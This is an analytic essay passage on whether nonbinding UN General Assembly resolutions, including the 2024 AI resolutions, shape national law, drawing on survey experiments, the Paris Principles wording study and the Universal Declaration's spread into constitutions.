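The AI resolutions are very shallow. If the sceptics are right, nearly every government will be able to say it is acting in line with them, its AI policy will follow from plans older than March 2024, and governments will not act on demanding requests such as paragraph 5. Once a researcher accounts for those older plans, sponsoring the resolutions should make no difference to a government's policy.

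This argument is strongest where every state is tempted to cheat, as on arms or trade, but some of what the Assembly encourages on AI creates little such temptation. If most countries agree on one way to label AI-generated images, few companies gain by using an incompatible label, so agreement might be enough without any penalty. The argument is also strongest for governments that already knew what they wanted, and many small countries had no AI policy in early 2024. A text that lists what an AI strategy normally covers might change what a ministry with two officials writes, because they had no other plan. An effect is therefore most likely to be found in small, poor countries and in technical standards, and least likely in the United States, China and the European Union.

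### Two texts instead of one

Gregory Shaffer and Mark Pollack argue in *Hard vs. Soft Law* (2010) that soft and binding law do not always support each other. They do when powerful states broadly agree, but when those states disagree about who should gain, each promotes the text that suits it in whichever organisation favours its position most, and the texts undercut one another. In one of their cases, genetically modified crops, the United States relied on world trade rules while the European Union backed a biosafety protocol that gave importing countries more room for caution, and each set of rules made the meaning of the other less certain.

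For AI, this would let governments pick the resolution they prefer. An official who does not want to require incident reports or impact assessments could point out that the more recent resolution does not mention them. Both books that Aydin reviewed also found that international organisations have more influence when they promote a single dominant model, which would be a reason to expect less from two AI resolutions than from one.

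But the conditions that Shaffer and Pollack describe are only partly present, because a government could follow both AI resolutions without contradiction. The Assembly's rival resolutions on cybersecurity compete much more clearly.

The table shows what each account would lead an observer to expect after the two AI resolutions.

| If this is how it works | An observer should find |
|---|---|
| Persuasion | Governments with no AI campaign at home adopt testing or labelling rules and talk about their standing abroad |
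| Learning | Countries whose officials attended the training adopt what worked elsewhere and drop what did not |
| Emulation | Laws repeat the Assembly's wording but have little money or staff behind them |
| Campaigners at home | Groups and courts quote paragraph 5 of 78/265 before a policy changes |
| Hardening | Governments open negotiations, and "encourages" turns into "shall" |
| A powerful backer | Countries that depend on American or Chinese trade or aid move first |
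| Promises that cost nothing | New laws follow plans older than March 2024, and costly requests go unanswered |
| Competing texts | Each government quotes only the resolution that suits it |

The two resolutions came three months apart, so almost any law that followed the first also followed the second, and timing can't separate their effects. The content of a law is a better guide. Rules on testing before use or on incident reports would point to 78/265, or to the G7 code that influenced it, and a new chapter on AI in a development plan would point to 78/311.

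### Does the UN's name win support?

Persuasion and campaigning both depend partly on public opinion, and researchers can test that part directly. They tell some people, chosen at random, that the UN supports a policy, tell others nothing, and compare the two groups' answers. Random assignment rules out a selection effect.

Linos (2011), in *Diffusion through Democracy*, argues that foreign examples influence governments through voters. Most voters cannot judge a plan for health insurance or maternity leave. A politician who says that the UN recommends it, or that most rich countries already have it, reassures them that the idea is not eccentric. Linos tested this on representative samples of Americans. Some heard only about the policy. Others heard that Canada had it, that most Western countries had it, or that American experts or the UN recommended it. The UN version of the health question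 began with a statement that the UN recommends health insurance for all citizens in every country.

Goodman (2013), in *Linos Book Symposium*, reports that support rose substantially for both policies, even when the question included a tax increase. Republicans responded more than Democrats did, which is surprising given their party's usual view of the UN. Goodman warns that this comparison may be biased, because it seems to cover only people who initially opposed the policy, and a Republican who opposes paid leave is a more typical party member than a Democrat who does.

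Goodman also disagrees with Linos about why people changed their minds. If the UN's name gives people information, those who know least about a policy should respond most. When people heard about other Western countries, support for maternity leave rose by 30 percent among the poorly informed and 16 percent among the well informed. But when they heard about the UN, the two groups did not differ significantly on either policy. Goodman thinks many people simply want to conform.

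If conformity explains the result, the most persuasive fact a government could cite about resolution 78/265 is that no country voted against it, and the resolution's contents would hardly matter. Linos also compared the family policies of OECD countries and found that governments tend to copy the countries whose news their citizens follow, so a law in a large neighbouring country may have more influence than anything the Assembly adopts.

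*United Nations endorsement and support for human rights* (Anjum, Chilton and Usman, 2021) reports a survey experiment with 614 people in Pakistan, conducted in December 2014 and January 2015. Interviewers asked them about four reforms from a UN committee's report on women's rights. The reforms would reserve more legislative seats for women, stop people who commit "honour" crimes from negotiating pardons, raise the minimum age of marriage for girls from 16 to 18, and repeat the vote wherever women cast less than a tenth of the ballots. Interviewers told half of the respondents that the proposals came from the UN.

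Among people who did not know of the UN's role, 48 percent agreed with the reforms, compared with 65 percent of those who did, according to OpenGlobalRights' *Using experiments to improve women’s rights in Pakistan*. Chilton puts the effect at about half a point on a five-point scale, which is large for a single sentence. People who knew of the UN's role were also more willing to take steps to support the reforms, but knowing made no difference to respondents who lacked confidence in the UN. For safety, the interviewers worked on university campuses in Islamabad, among students and teachers whom the researchers thought especially likely to respond to the UN, so the effect is probably near the top of what one could expect in the country as a whole.

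*How can international organizations shape public opinion?* (Greenhill 2020) reports two experiments with Americans, one on a scheme to reduce deforestation and the other on resettling Syrian refugees. Support from the UN moved opinion more than support from organisations known for technical expertise or from prominent campaign groups. This suggests that the General Assembly could influence opinion on AI even though it has no particular expertise in the subject.

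The clearest null result comes from Japan. In *When International Organizations Help Domestic Leaders Avoid Blame for Unpopular Policies*, Kuzushima, Umeyama and colleagues (2024) asked 6,391 people in 2023 about raising the consumption tax from 10 to 12 percent. Some read that the government had pointed to praise for the increase from the UN, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) or the G7. This is closer to real politics than the other experiments, because people usually hear about the UN's view from someone with an agenda. On a seven-point scale, the G7's praise raised support for the tax by 0.18 points and for the government by 0.17. The IMF's praise raised each by about 0.11. The UN's praise changed support for the tax by -0.01 and for the government by 0.07, neither significantly different from zero.

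Researchers looked for a UN effect and did not find one, but the experiment could have missed a small one. The IMF's effect on support for the tax fell just short of statistical significance, and the UN group was about as large as the IMF group. The experiment would therefore probably have detected a UN effect as big as the G7's, but might well have missed one half that size. Even the G7's effect was small next to the one in Pakistan, at about 3 percent of the scale's range compared with 12 percent.

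Kuzushima and colleagues found that endorsements worked best on respondents who thought the organisation reflected Japan's interests, although they had expected people to trust neutral experts most. If the same holds for AI, a UN text would help a government most in countries where people think the UN reflects their interests. The researchers suggest that the UN's endorsement may have less influence on economic questions than on war, human rights or the environment. AI could be treated as either kind of question, depending on whether a minister presents a rule as protecting people's rights or as managing an industry.

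### What people want from AI rules

Gallego, Kuo and Raviv, in *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, surveyed 45,135 people in the United States, China, India, Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom between June and August 2024, as the Assembly was adopting the Chinese-led resolution. Respondents chose between pairs of imaginary international agreements on AI that varied at random in how many countries took part, who led the drafting, how states would enforce the agreement and which problem it covered. People in all six countries preferred agreements led by the UN to those led by the United States, China, the EU or India and Brazil. They also liked broad participation, some form of enforcement, and a focus on protecting users' data.

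Broad participation is the only one of these that both resolutions had. Each was also, in a sense, both a UN text and a great-power text, and a newspaper could truthfully describe it as either.

A later survey found less enthusiasm for international rules in the countries that matter most. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran the same kind of experiment with 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. On average, respondents preferred international rules to national ones by only about 3 percentage points, while they preferred safety to innovation by 12 points. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference. Support for international rules was strongest for AI in warfare, which neither resolution covers.

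These two surveys measured which kinds of agreement people prefer. Neither tested whether a particular rule, such as an obligation to test AI systems before use, becomes more popular once people learn that the General Assembly has encouraged it. Testing that would require an experiment like the one in Pakistan, preferably with one group told that the United States led work on the text and another told that China did.

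### From opinion to law

Everyone in an experiment's treatment group learns what the UN recommends, but hardly anyone outside the experiment does. If one Pakistani in twenty heard about the UN's proposals and each reacted as the Islamabad sample did, national support would rise by less than one percentage point. Mikulaschek and Parizek (2025), in *How media coverage shapes the effect of IOs on public attitudes*, argue that news coverage decides whether an international organisation's message reaches the public. *The first image reversed* adds that many people who follow such news already dislike these organisations and may interpret the message differently than intended.

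In *No Entry in a Pandemic*, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023) found in experiments that support for closing borders fell substantially when people learned that the World Health Organization advised against it. Many governments closed their borders anyway during the COVID-19 pandemic. Kobayashi and colleagues think an important reason was that the public did not know about the advice. The General Assembly's AI resolutions got far less attention than the World Health Organization did in 2020.

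Governments also aren't obliged to follow public opinion. Lundgren and Tallberg found strong support for regulating AI in all seven countries, with the highest support in China, the United Kingdom and the United States. Americans put safety ahead of innovation by one of the widest margins, while their government puts innovation first. If voters already want AI rules, a UN endorsement can change few minds, and something other than public opinion must be holding up legislation, such as lobbying or rivalry with China.

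In Pakistan, the province of Punjab passed a law to protect women from violence in 2016, and the National Assembly passed bills on rape and honour killings. Anjum and colleagues could not say whether the UN had made any difference. Even if the laws had matched the UN's proposals word for word, that would not have shown the UN's influence, because it probably recommends reforms that already have a chance of passing.

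## A statistical test from human rights: the Paris Principles

Katerina Linos, who also ran the American experiments on the UN's name, and the political scientist Tom Pegram had no comparison group of countries, so they compared clauses within one nonbinding UN text that mixes firm and hedged wording. In *The Language of Compromise in International Agreements* (2016), they checked which of those clauses governments put into their own laws.

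The Paris Principles are standards for national human rights institutions, which are public agencies that states set up to protect human rights and that are supposed to work independently of the government. Most of these institutions receive complaints from individuals, and many also comment on draft laws. The General Assembly endorsed the Principles without a vote in resolution 48/134 of December 1993. About twenty such institutions existed before 1990, and more than a hundred existed by the time Linos and Pegram wrote.

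### An accident of drafting

Comparing firm clauses with vague ones usually involves a selection effect, because governments accept firm language where they expect compliance to be easy and insist on caveats where they don't. A good test needs a text whose drafters chose the wording without regard to how hard compliance would be, and the Paris Principles come close.

In October 1991 the UN held a three-day workshop in Paris with the modest aim of encouraging existing institutions and helping them cooperate. Few people expected it to produce a document, and many governments stayed away. Fifty people from 35 countries attended, mostly from national institutions, campaign groups and international bodies. They spent two days describing how their institutions worked. Meanwhile, four of them, from the institutions of Australia, France, Mexico and the Philippines, privately wrote a draft. They presented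 it on the last day, and the participants adopted it unanimously without debate.

The four drafters relied on the kinds of institution they knew. The Australian commissioner had brought a paper modelled on Australia's human rights commission, and the French, who had the largest delegation and set the agenda, also had a commission. Commissions have several members and a broad remit. The other common model was the ombudsman, a single official who investigates citizens' complaints, but hardly any of Latin America's human rights ombudsmen were in Paris. David Mason, a former assistant to the Australian commissioner, told Pegram that "we literally did not know that the Spanish Defensor del Pueblo existed", referring to Spain's ombudsman. Powers typical of ombudsmen got weak wording or none because the drafters had not heard of them, not because governments feared them. Two years later the Assembly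 endorsed the text unchanged, and observers suspect that many delegations did not know what they were endorsing.

### Firm and flexible wording

Linos and Pegram call wording firm when it is precise, unconditional and not optional, and flexible otherwise. In their example, an obligation to destroy 1,000 tons of a chemical is firm. An obligation to destroy "substantial quantities", to make efforts to destroy 1,000 tons, or to destroy 1,000 tons if national security allows is flexible, because a government that destroyed 500 tons could argue that it had complied.

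The Paris Principles mostly make this distinction with the words "shall" and "may". For instance, an institution "shall" have a broad mandate, but it "may be authorized to hear and consider complaints", as the two researchers write in Good Authority, a website where political scientists explain their work. They sorted 22 safeguards, which are features that make an institution more independent or more powerful. A second international lawyer repeated the sorting and agreed on 21 of the 22.

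| Wording | Safeguards | Share present in older institutions | Importance (out of 5) | Difficulty (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm (8) | Broad mandate; basis in constitution or statute; investigations on its own initiative; civil society members; bringing national law into line with international standards; education; advice on legislation; contact with international organisations | 63% | 4.5 | 2.5 |
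| Flexible (9) | No government members; appointment by someone other than the executive; long terms; reappointment; individual complaints; enforcement powers; referral of complaints; power to compel evidence; annual report | 64% | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Omitted (5) | Immunity for its leaders; no dismissal without cause; submissions to courts; oversight of prisons; a single head | 48% | 4.1 | 2.2 |

The first two rows of the table are similar, which suggests that the drafters did not reserve firm wording for easy or minor safeguards. Firm and flexible safeguards were about equally common in older institutions and had caused about the same amount of controversy at the meeting. The 36 experts whom the researchers surveyed also rated them about equally hard to introduce. The drafters did not follow an earlier template that the UN had abandoned in 1978, which contained six of the eight firm safeguards,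 five of the nine flexible ones and four of the five omitted ones.

The experts rated the firm safeguards as somewhat more important than the flexible ones, so governments might have adopted the firm ones because of their importance. But the experts gave these ratings in 2013, and the Principles could have shaped their opinions over the previous two decades.

### What governments did

Those who doubt that easily made promises change behaviour would expect the wording to make little difference. Most international lawyers expected firm clauses to work best, flexible ones to work somewhat and omitted ones to have no effect. Linos and Pegram added a third possibility. A government that wants to look respectable but fears a powerful watchdog might put its effort into the firm clauses, where monitors can catch violations, and do less on everything else.

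Law students read the founding rules of institutions in 107 countries and recorded which of the 22 safeguards each one had. The main analysis covers the 71 countries whose institutions date from after the Paris meeting. Every pairing of a country with a safeguard counts as one observation, and there are 1,539 of them. The model is a logistic regression:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = c + b₁ × firm + b₂ × flexible + controls

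Here p is the probability that the country adopted the safeguard, "firm" and "flexible" are each 1 or 0, and omitted safeguards are the baseline. The term c is a separate constant for each country, so the model compares safeguards within the same country, and a country's wealth or politics cannot explain why it adopted one safeguard but not another. The controls are how common the safeguard was before Paris, how controversial it was at the meeting and whether it was in the 1978 template.

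The estimate for b₁ is 1.14 (standard error 0.18), so the odds that a country adopted a safeguard were about three times as high if the Principles firmly recommended it as if they omitted it. The estimate for b₂ is -0.03 (standard error 0.17), so countries were no more likely to adopt a flexibly recommended safeguard than one that the Principles omitted. When Linos and Pegram added the experts' ratings of importance and difficulty, the estimate for firm wording fell only to 1.08. This makes it unlikely that governments adopted the firmly recommended safeguards simply because they mattered more.

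Another version of the model replaces the country constants with measures such as income and level of democracy. It estimates that a country had a 55 percent chance of adopting an omitted safeguard and a 74 percent chance of adopting a firm one. The gap was much larger among authoritarian states (42 and 81 percent) than among democracies (60 and 73 percent). Flexible wording made no significant difference in either group.

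Linos and Pegram did not find an effect of flexible wording on adoption. They can rule out an effect as large as that of firm wording, but they could have missed a small one. Given the standard error, a flexible clause could raise the odds of adoption by as much as a third or lower them by a similar proportion.

### Did authoritarian states do less?

Linos and Pegram also compared institutions founded before the Paris meeting with those founded after it. The table gives the estimated probability that an institution had a given safeguard.

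| Countries | Firm, before | Firm, after | Flexible, before | Flexible, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 65% | 78% | 65% | 58% |
| Democracies | 65% | 76% | 65% | 64% |
| Authoritarian states | 65% | 81% | 64% | 44% |

Firm safeguards became more common everywhere. Flexible ones became 20 percentage points less common in authoritarian states, a statistically significant fall. Safeguards the Principles omit also became rarer there, though that fall could be chance. This fits the idea that authoritarian governments met the firm demands and cut back on the other safeguards.

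But this half of the study is weaker, as Linos and Pegram acknowledge, because it compares different countries. Its baseline is also small, because only nine of the 30 authoritarian states in the comparison founded their institutions before Paris.

The comparison could also mislead if an authoritarian government that would never have created a human rights institution by itself set up a weak one in 2000 because the UN was promoting them. This would lower the later group's average and look like reduced effort, even though the country had gone from having no institution to having a weak one. The earlier and later founders were similar in wealth, democracy and respect for human rights, which makes the comparison more believable but doesn't show that they were equally willing to create an institution.

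Linos and Pegram's *Architects of Their Own Making* (2016) reports that institutions founded after the UN endorsed the Principles had about as many safeguards as earlier ones. Taken with the table, this suggests that the Principles changed which safeguards governments chose more than how many.

Chile shows how the wording worked in a national debate. Conservatives had stalled a human rights institution for years because they feared it would reopen the issue of the Pinochet dictatorship's crimes. When Chile created one in 2009, the president said the law "strictly adheres to the Paris Principles". The new institute had members from civil society and a mandate to work with international organisations. The Principles firmly recommend both features, which were rare in older Latin American institutions.

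The institute could not hear individual complaints, however. Antonio Viera-Gallo, the minister who defended the bill, argued that under the Principles this power was "not indispensable". The UN's human rights representative for the region, Robert Garretón, objected that the institute would be the only one in Latin America without it. Viera-Gallo's other reason was that Chile's prosecutors already had a near-monopoly on such cases, so he might have left the power out anyway. But the Principles' flexible clause made the omission easier to defend.

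### Objections

The main result is less precise than its 1,539 observations suggest, because Linos and Pegram are testing the effect of wording, which varies only across the 22 safeguards, not across countries. Only five omitted safeguards serve as the baseline, so one or two unusual ones could distort the comparison. For example, no older institution had the power to make submissions to courts. They examined each safeguard separately and dropped the unusual ones, and the pattern held. Almost every firm safeguard that still had room to spread did so, and almost none of the others did.

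A second problem is that the firmly worded safeguards were mostly features of the commission model. A government that copied that model as a package would have adopted them together, and might have done so even if the drafters had used "may" throughout. Chile and Uruguay are partial evidence against this explanation, because the ombudsman was the obvious regional model for both countries, and politicians and campaigners in Chile argued about individual phrases in the Principles.

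Global Anticorruption Blog's *More on International Principles for Anticorruption Agencies* questions whether the drafting was an accident. Governments let a handful of practitioners write the text and then endorsed it without discussion, perhaps because they did not take it seriously. If so, the findings might not apply to texts that governments care about. This doesn't affect the comparison between clauses of the Principles, but it limits what anyone can infer about a resolution that diplomats have fought over for weeks.

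The study's most important limit is that it cannot separate the effect of firm wording from the effect of enforcement. A network of the institutions themselves grades its members against the Principles, and Linos and Pegram suspect that firm clauses spread partly because an institution needed all of them for an "A". That grade brings speaking rights in the UN's Human Rights Council but apparently no money. The network also downgraded the institutions of Sri Lanka, Honduras, Thailand and Venezuela between 2007 and 2015.

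The Global Anticorruption Blog points out that a government can also use an "A" grade to deflect criticism of how its agency behaves. Linos and Pegram's *What Works in Human Rights Institutions?* (2017) cites a complaint by the campaign group Alkarama that Qatar's committee kept its "A" despite lacking independence from the government.

Other pressures also shaped these institutions. *The design of national human rights institutions*, a study of global patterns, finds stronger institutions in countries that receive more American development aid and in countries that must satisfy the European Union to join. These pressures could explain why some countries have stronger institutions than others, but they don't easily explain why the same country adopts the firm safeguards and skips the flexible ones, unless donors were using the Principles as a checklist.

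Finally, the study includes only countries that created an institution. It is good evidence that an Assembly text influenced the design of national agencies, but much weaker evidence that the text caused governments to create them, since many might have done so anyway after the Cold War ended.

### From design to results

An institution can have every safeguard in the table written into law and still lack staff or courage. Experts surveyed for the 2016 study rated institutions with more safeguards as more effective, including in authoritarian states, but the researchers left a proper test for later work.

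*What Works in Human Rights Institutions?* concludes from statistics and case studies that formal safeguards contribute greatly to an institution's effectiveness, even in authoritarian countries and those in transition to democracy. The power to handle complaints was particularly useful because it helped institutions build broad public support. The Danish Institute for Human Rights' research review (2018) also highlights complaint handling, along with public legitimacy, national inquiries and formal safeguards.

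This result is awkward for the Principles, which made complaint-handling optional because their drafters were unfamiliar with ombudsmen. Chile's minister could therefore leave out one of the most valuable powers and still say that he had followed the UN's standard. Among the older institutions, 94 percent had that power before the Principles existed.

### The same test on the AI resolutions

Linos and Pegram's rule can be applied to any text that tells governments what to do. They tried it on the 2015 Paris climate agreement, in which the clauses on long-term emission cuts are firm and those on adapting to a warmer climate are flexible, and warned that governments might neglect adaptation. The rule sorts the 28 operative paragraphs in the two AI resolutions as follows.

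| Coding | 78/265 (US-led) | 78/311 (China-led) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | None | 1 (paragraph 15) | 1 |
| Flexible | 10 (paragraphs 1 to 10) | 12 (paragraphs 1 to 11 and 13) | 22 |
| No request or commitment | 3 (paragraphs 11 to 13) | 2 (paragraphs 12 and 14) | 5 |

The only firm request in either resolution is for the Secretary-General to report at a set session. The phrase "within existing resources, processes and documents" lets the Secretary-General put the findings in a document the UN is already producing, but it does not make the report optional. Anyone can check whether the report appeared. However, the request applies to the UN's own staff, not to national governments.

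Paragraph 6 of the US-led resolution is flexible on all three grounds. The Assembly only "encourages" states to act, defers to their national priorities and uses phrases such as "effective measures". These hedges open the paragraph, so they apply to all 17 items below it, including testing, incident reports and labels. Counting every lettered item in the resolution separately would give 50 units, of which 44 are flexible and still only one is firm.

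The request in 78/311 that states put AI into their development plans is precise and easy to verify, but it is also optional and conditional, so a government that ignored it could say that its circumstances were different.

Paragraph 5 of the US-led resolution, on giving up certain AI systems, is the hardest to classify because the Assembly "calls upon" states to act and does not mention national priorities. The paragraph fails the strict test because it does not define "undue risks". A more lenient reader could reasonably call it firm, because Linos and Pegram counted the broad mandate in the Paris Principles as firm even though nobody can measure breadth exactly.

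A much looser test would count every paragraph that makes a request using "calls upon", "urges" or "requests". Eleven of the 28 paragraphs do, four in the US-led resolution and seven in the China-led one. Five of these address the UN or other international organisations. The other six address states or "the international community", and most of them concern broad aims such as strengthening cooperation. Even this looser test therefore finds very little that a monitor could use to check whether a particular government had complied.

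The Assembly could have used firm wording on the same subjects, for example that states shall require companies to label AI-generated video by 1 January 2027. On that day, a campaigner could have listed the countries without such a rule. In 1991, the Assembly set deadlines of this kind for driftnet fishing.

### What the study would predict for AI

If Linos and Pegram's results apply to AI, the AI resolutions should have had little or no effect on the content of national AI policies. Governments would adopt the measures that the Assembly encourages no more often than comparable measures that it left out. Researchers could check this by comparing the testing, incident reports and labels in 78/265 with measures that neither resolution mentions, such as licences for developers or protection for whistleblowers, to see which became more common in national laws after March 2024.

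Such a comparison would be biased towards finding an effect, because the G7 and the US government already favoured many of the measures in 78/265. If the encouraged measures still spread no faster than the others, that would be strong evidence against an effect, but a faster spread might be due to their earlier popularity.

In Linos and Pegram's account, governments neglect flexible tasks so that they can concentrate on firm ones. The AI resolutions contain no firm tasks, so the study does not predict that they will lead authoritarian states to do less on AI. More likely, the resolutions will not change what these states do.

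There are three reasons to doubt even that prediction. First, nobody has tested a text made up almost entirely of flexible clauses. Governments could prove their good faith under the Paris Principles by adopting the firm safeguards, but governments that want credit for following the AI resolutions have only flexible requests to choose from. Second, Linos and Pegram acknowledge that their finding on flexible wording might not hold for texts that states negotiate themselves, since governments may feel more committed to wording they helped to write. Governments negotiated the AI resolutions but had almost no part in drafting the Principles. Third, Linos and Pegram expected flexible clauses to help in countries that find a policy easy, by putting a new item on the agenda. They found no sign of this in democracies, but those democracies had already agreed to create an agency and were deciding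 how to design it, unlike the many small states that had no AI policy in early 2024.

The conditions that helped the firm clauses of the Paris Principles do not exist for AI. No body grades national AI policies against either resolution, and no government loses a seat or a right to speak if it ignores them. The Principles also describe a single agency, so a monitor can easily compare its founding law with a list of requirements. Neither AI resolution contains a design for an agency, and their requests cover regulation, foreign aid, schooling, data and trade, which in most countries belong to different ministries. A monitor would therefore have trouble deciding what to grade.

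Firmer wording might have reduced support for the resolutions. Linos and Pegram looked at a dozen countries where they would have expected active human rights institutions but found none. In most cases, war, dictatorship or isolation seemed to be the obstacle, and different wording would not have helped. However, they found tentative evidence that Pakistan, Iran and China might have acted sooner if the firm clauses had been more flexible.

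## UN declarations written into constitutions, statutes and court rulings

Linos and Pegram studied the founding laws of one kind of agency. Other researchers have traced the wording of General Assembly resolutions through national law more widely. They have paid most attention to the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights, but the influence of the 2007 Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples is unusually easy to trace in Canada's legislatures and courts. The Assembly adopted both declarations as resolutions, and they were no more binding on states than its two resolutions on AI.

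### What states do with a resolution after the vote

Legal scholars mostly study how much authority a resolution has when the Assembly adopts it. *The Legal Significance of Resolutions within Domestic Legal Systems* (Deplano, 2022) instead examines how states later incorporate resolutions into domestic law, a subject on which Deplano found no earlier scholarship. The chapter is part of a book that also covers how states treat resolutions in the Assembly and in their dealings with one another.

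Deplano found that states routinely refer to resolutions but rely on some far more than others. A resolution has legal force in a country because that country chose to rely on it, and the choice depends on the circumstances. She concluded that generalisations about the force of resolutions in domestic law are "neither convincing nor useful".

Deplano's finding challenges Ramsden's test, whose criteria are firm wording and a large majority. On her account, a government may ignore a resolution that passes the test and base a law on one that fails it. But her finding doesn't settle whether resolutions change policy, because a government that chooses to use one may have wanted the same policy anyway.

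### The Universal Declaration and later constitutions

One resolution, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, can be tested statistically because enough national texts can be compared with it. The General Assembly adopted it in December 1948 by 48 votes to none, with eight abstentions. Elkins, Ginsburg and Simmons (2013), in *Getting to Rights*, compared it with constitutions written since 1789, using a database that records which of 74 rights each one contains. They measured the similarity of two documents as the share of 72 of these rights that both include or both omit.

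The measure counts rights missing from both documents as agreement. The Declaration contains only 35 of the 74 rights, so a constitution with no rights would still agree with it on about half the list. Even so, constitutions written after 1948 are clearly more similar to the Declaration than earlier ones. They are also longer. Constitutions in force in 1948 had 18 of the rights on average. The nine written in 1947 averaged 17.6, and the six written in 1949 averaged 31.

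Elkins and colleagues then tested whether the Declaration's own rights spread faster than other rights. They counted how many of 350 constitutions written after 1948 contained each right and fitted a Poisson regression, which is a model for counts:

ln(expected count) = a + b₁ × share in 1948 + b₂ × age + b₃ × in the Declaration

Here "share in 1948" is the proportion of constitutions that already had the right, "age" is the time since the right first appeared in any constitution, and the last variable is 1 for rights in the Declaration and 0 for others. The estimate of e^b₃ is 1.53, with a standard error of 0.03. A right that would otherwise have appeared in 100 of the 350 constitutions would therefore have appeared in about 153 if the Declaration included it. The standard error is probably too small, because the model assumes that drafters in different countries decide independently, but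 many copied their neighbours or former rulers.

The larger problem is that the Declaration resembled the constitutions written around the same time. Of the constitutions in force in 1948, those of Haiti (1946) and Iceland (1944) matched it most closely, while the United States Constitution ranked in the bottom fifth. A constitution's age predicted how similar it was to the Declaration, but its country's wealth, population, region and seat on the Security Council did not. So a constitution of 1950 might resemble the Declaration only because both resemble the constitutions of 1946. The rights that ended up in the Declaration were also spreading faster than other rights before 1948.

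### Rival drafts and a lost right

Two of the researchers and a new co-author returned to this problem in *Imagining a world without the Universal Declaration of Human Rights* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2017), using a longer list of 116 rights, half of which are in the Declaration. They found that constitutions began to resemble the Declaration more closely in 1943, five years before the General Assembly adopted it.

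They then looked for choices that the drafters of the Universal Declaration might easily have made differently. Rival declarations by lawyers, campaigners and the novelist H. G. Wells show what else could have been included. Some omissions were close to accidental. At least two-thirds of constitutions in 1945 guaranteed a right to petition the authorities, but the drafters could not agree on whether people should also be able to petition the UN itself, an idea the Soviet Union opposed. On 17 June 1948 the drafters voted to leave the article unnumbered at the end of the text and come back to it, but they never numbered it and it was left out. By 1965 only half of constitutions guaranteed the right.

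The new model covers 332 constitutions written after 1948. It compares rights that were equally common between the wars and appeared in the same number of rival drafts, and it accounts for whether the country's previous constitution included the right. Inclusion in the Declaration raised a right's chance of appearing in a later constitution by 11 percentage points, where the average chance was 32 percent. The effect was 26 points for rights in legal proceedings, such as the presumption of innocence, and 5 points for social and economic rights. A country's previous constitution mattered far more, because a right it contained was 50 points more likely to appear in the next one.

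The table shows the share of constitutions in force that contained each right. The 1945 figures are all multiples of one twenty-first, so they seem to come from only 21 constitutions.

| Right | 1945 | 1965 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 58 rights in the Declaration | 20% | 35% | 57% |
| Average of the 58 rights not in it | 12% | 15% | 29% |
| Self-development (in) | 0% | 10% | 18% |
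| Enjoying the benefits of science (in) | 0% | 1% | 12% |
| Petition (not in) | 67% | 50% | 57% |
| Ban on capital punishment (not in) | 14% | 14% | 33% |

In the table, the average share for rights left out of the Declaration more than doubled, contrary to Ginsburg's (2024) later claim that these rights did not become more popular. The Declaration's rights gained more in percentage points, but the others have grown proportionally faster since 1965. *Imagining a World without the Universal Declaration of Human Rights* (2022), the journal version of the study, concludes more cautiously that the Declaration "significantly accelerated" the adoption of certain rights. Many of those rights would presumably have spread without it, but later.

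The right to free development of one's personality is the best evidence that drafters of constitutions borrowed from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights itself. No constitution in force in 1948 guaranteed this right, but a tenth of constitutions did by 1965, before any global human rights treaty repeated the Declaration's contents. The right to enjoy the benefits of science is weaker evidence. Hardly any constitution had it in 1965, and a binding UN treaty included it the following year, so later drafters may have taken it from the treaty.

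Constitutional bans on torture followed a similar pattern. The Declaration prohibited torture in 1948, but most constitutions still did not mention it in the early 1980s. In 1984 the Assembly adopted a binding convention that requires the states that join it to legislate against torture. Of the 166 constitutions written after that, 137 (83%) ban torture, compared with 187 of the 552 written earlier (34%). Some of this rise came from the many constitutions written after the end of communism, but the nonbinding ban had much less effect in the 36 years before the convention.

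### A study that found no such effect

*The Declining Influence of the United States Constitution* (Law and Versteeg, 2012) examined 729 constitutions from 188 countries, adopted between 1946 and 2006, according to History News Network. In a summary on the law blog I-CONnect, Law and Versteeg reported no evidence that constitutions became more like the main human rights treaties after those treaties took effect. The constitutions of undemocratic countries tended to resemble the Universal Declaration more than those of other countries did, which fits the suspicion that governments copy rights they do not intend to respect.

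This is a real disagreement about the treaties, but it casts less doubt on the Declaration's influence, because data that begin in 1946 include hardly any constitutions from before 1948 to compare with later ones.

Drafters' references to the Declaration are more direct evidence. Of 461 constitutions written since 1948, 118 mention it and 59 formally incorporate it, according to the 2017 paper. *Getting to Rights* had counted only eight constitutions that incorporated a human rights document outside the preamble, so the total depends heavily on what coders count as incorporation. The 2017 paper also searched the transcripts of Brazil's constitutional debates. Delegates in 1987 and 1988 mentioned the Declaration about once every two days, slightly less often than the Bible, and mentioned the United States nearly seven times a day.

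### The declaration Canada voted against

Canada is a good case for studying a resolution's influence because its government initially opposed the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples. The General Assembly adopted the declaration on 13 September 2007 by 144 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. Canada, Australia, New Zealand and the United States voted against it. The Canadian government objected most to the articles on land and on Indigenous peoples' "free, prior and informed consent" to projects that affect them.

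Bolivia had supported the Declaration and quickly enacted Law 3760, which gave all 46 articles the force of national law on 7 November 2007. Its president, Evo Morales, was the first Indigenous person to hold the office, and an elected assembly was already writing a new constitution that would expand Indigenous rights. The law therefore shows how quickly a willing government can use a UN text, but it is weak evidence that the text changed the government's plans.

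Canada took almost fourteen years to pass a law implementing the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples. According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Incorporating UN General Assembly Declaratory Texts into Domestic Law?*, opposition members of parliament introduced bills to make federal law consistent with the Declaration in June 2008, February 2009 and January 2013 (Bill C-469), but none passed. The government endorsed the Declaration in November 2010 but called it "aspirational".

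Romeo Saganash, a Cree lawyer who had helped negotiate the Declaration, introduced Bill C-469 and two later bills. Parliament rejected one of the later bills in 2015. That year the Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which investigated the abuse of Indigenous children in residential schools, urged all levels of government to adopt and implement the Declaration. The Liberals promised to do so and won that year's election. The House of Commons passed Saganash's other bill in 2018, but it died in the Senate the following year.

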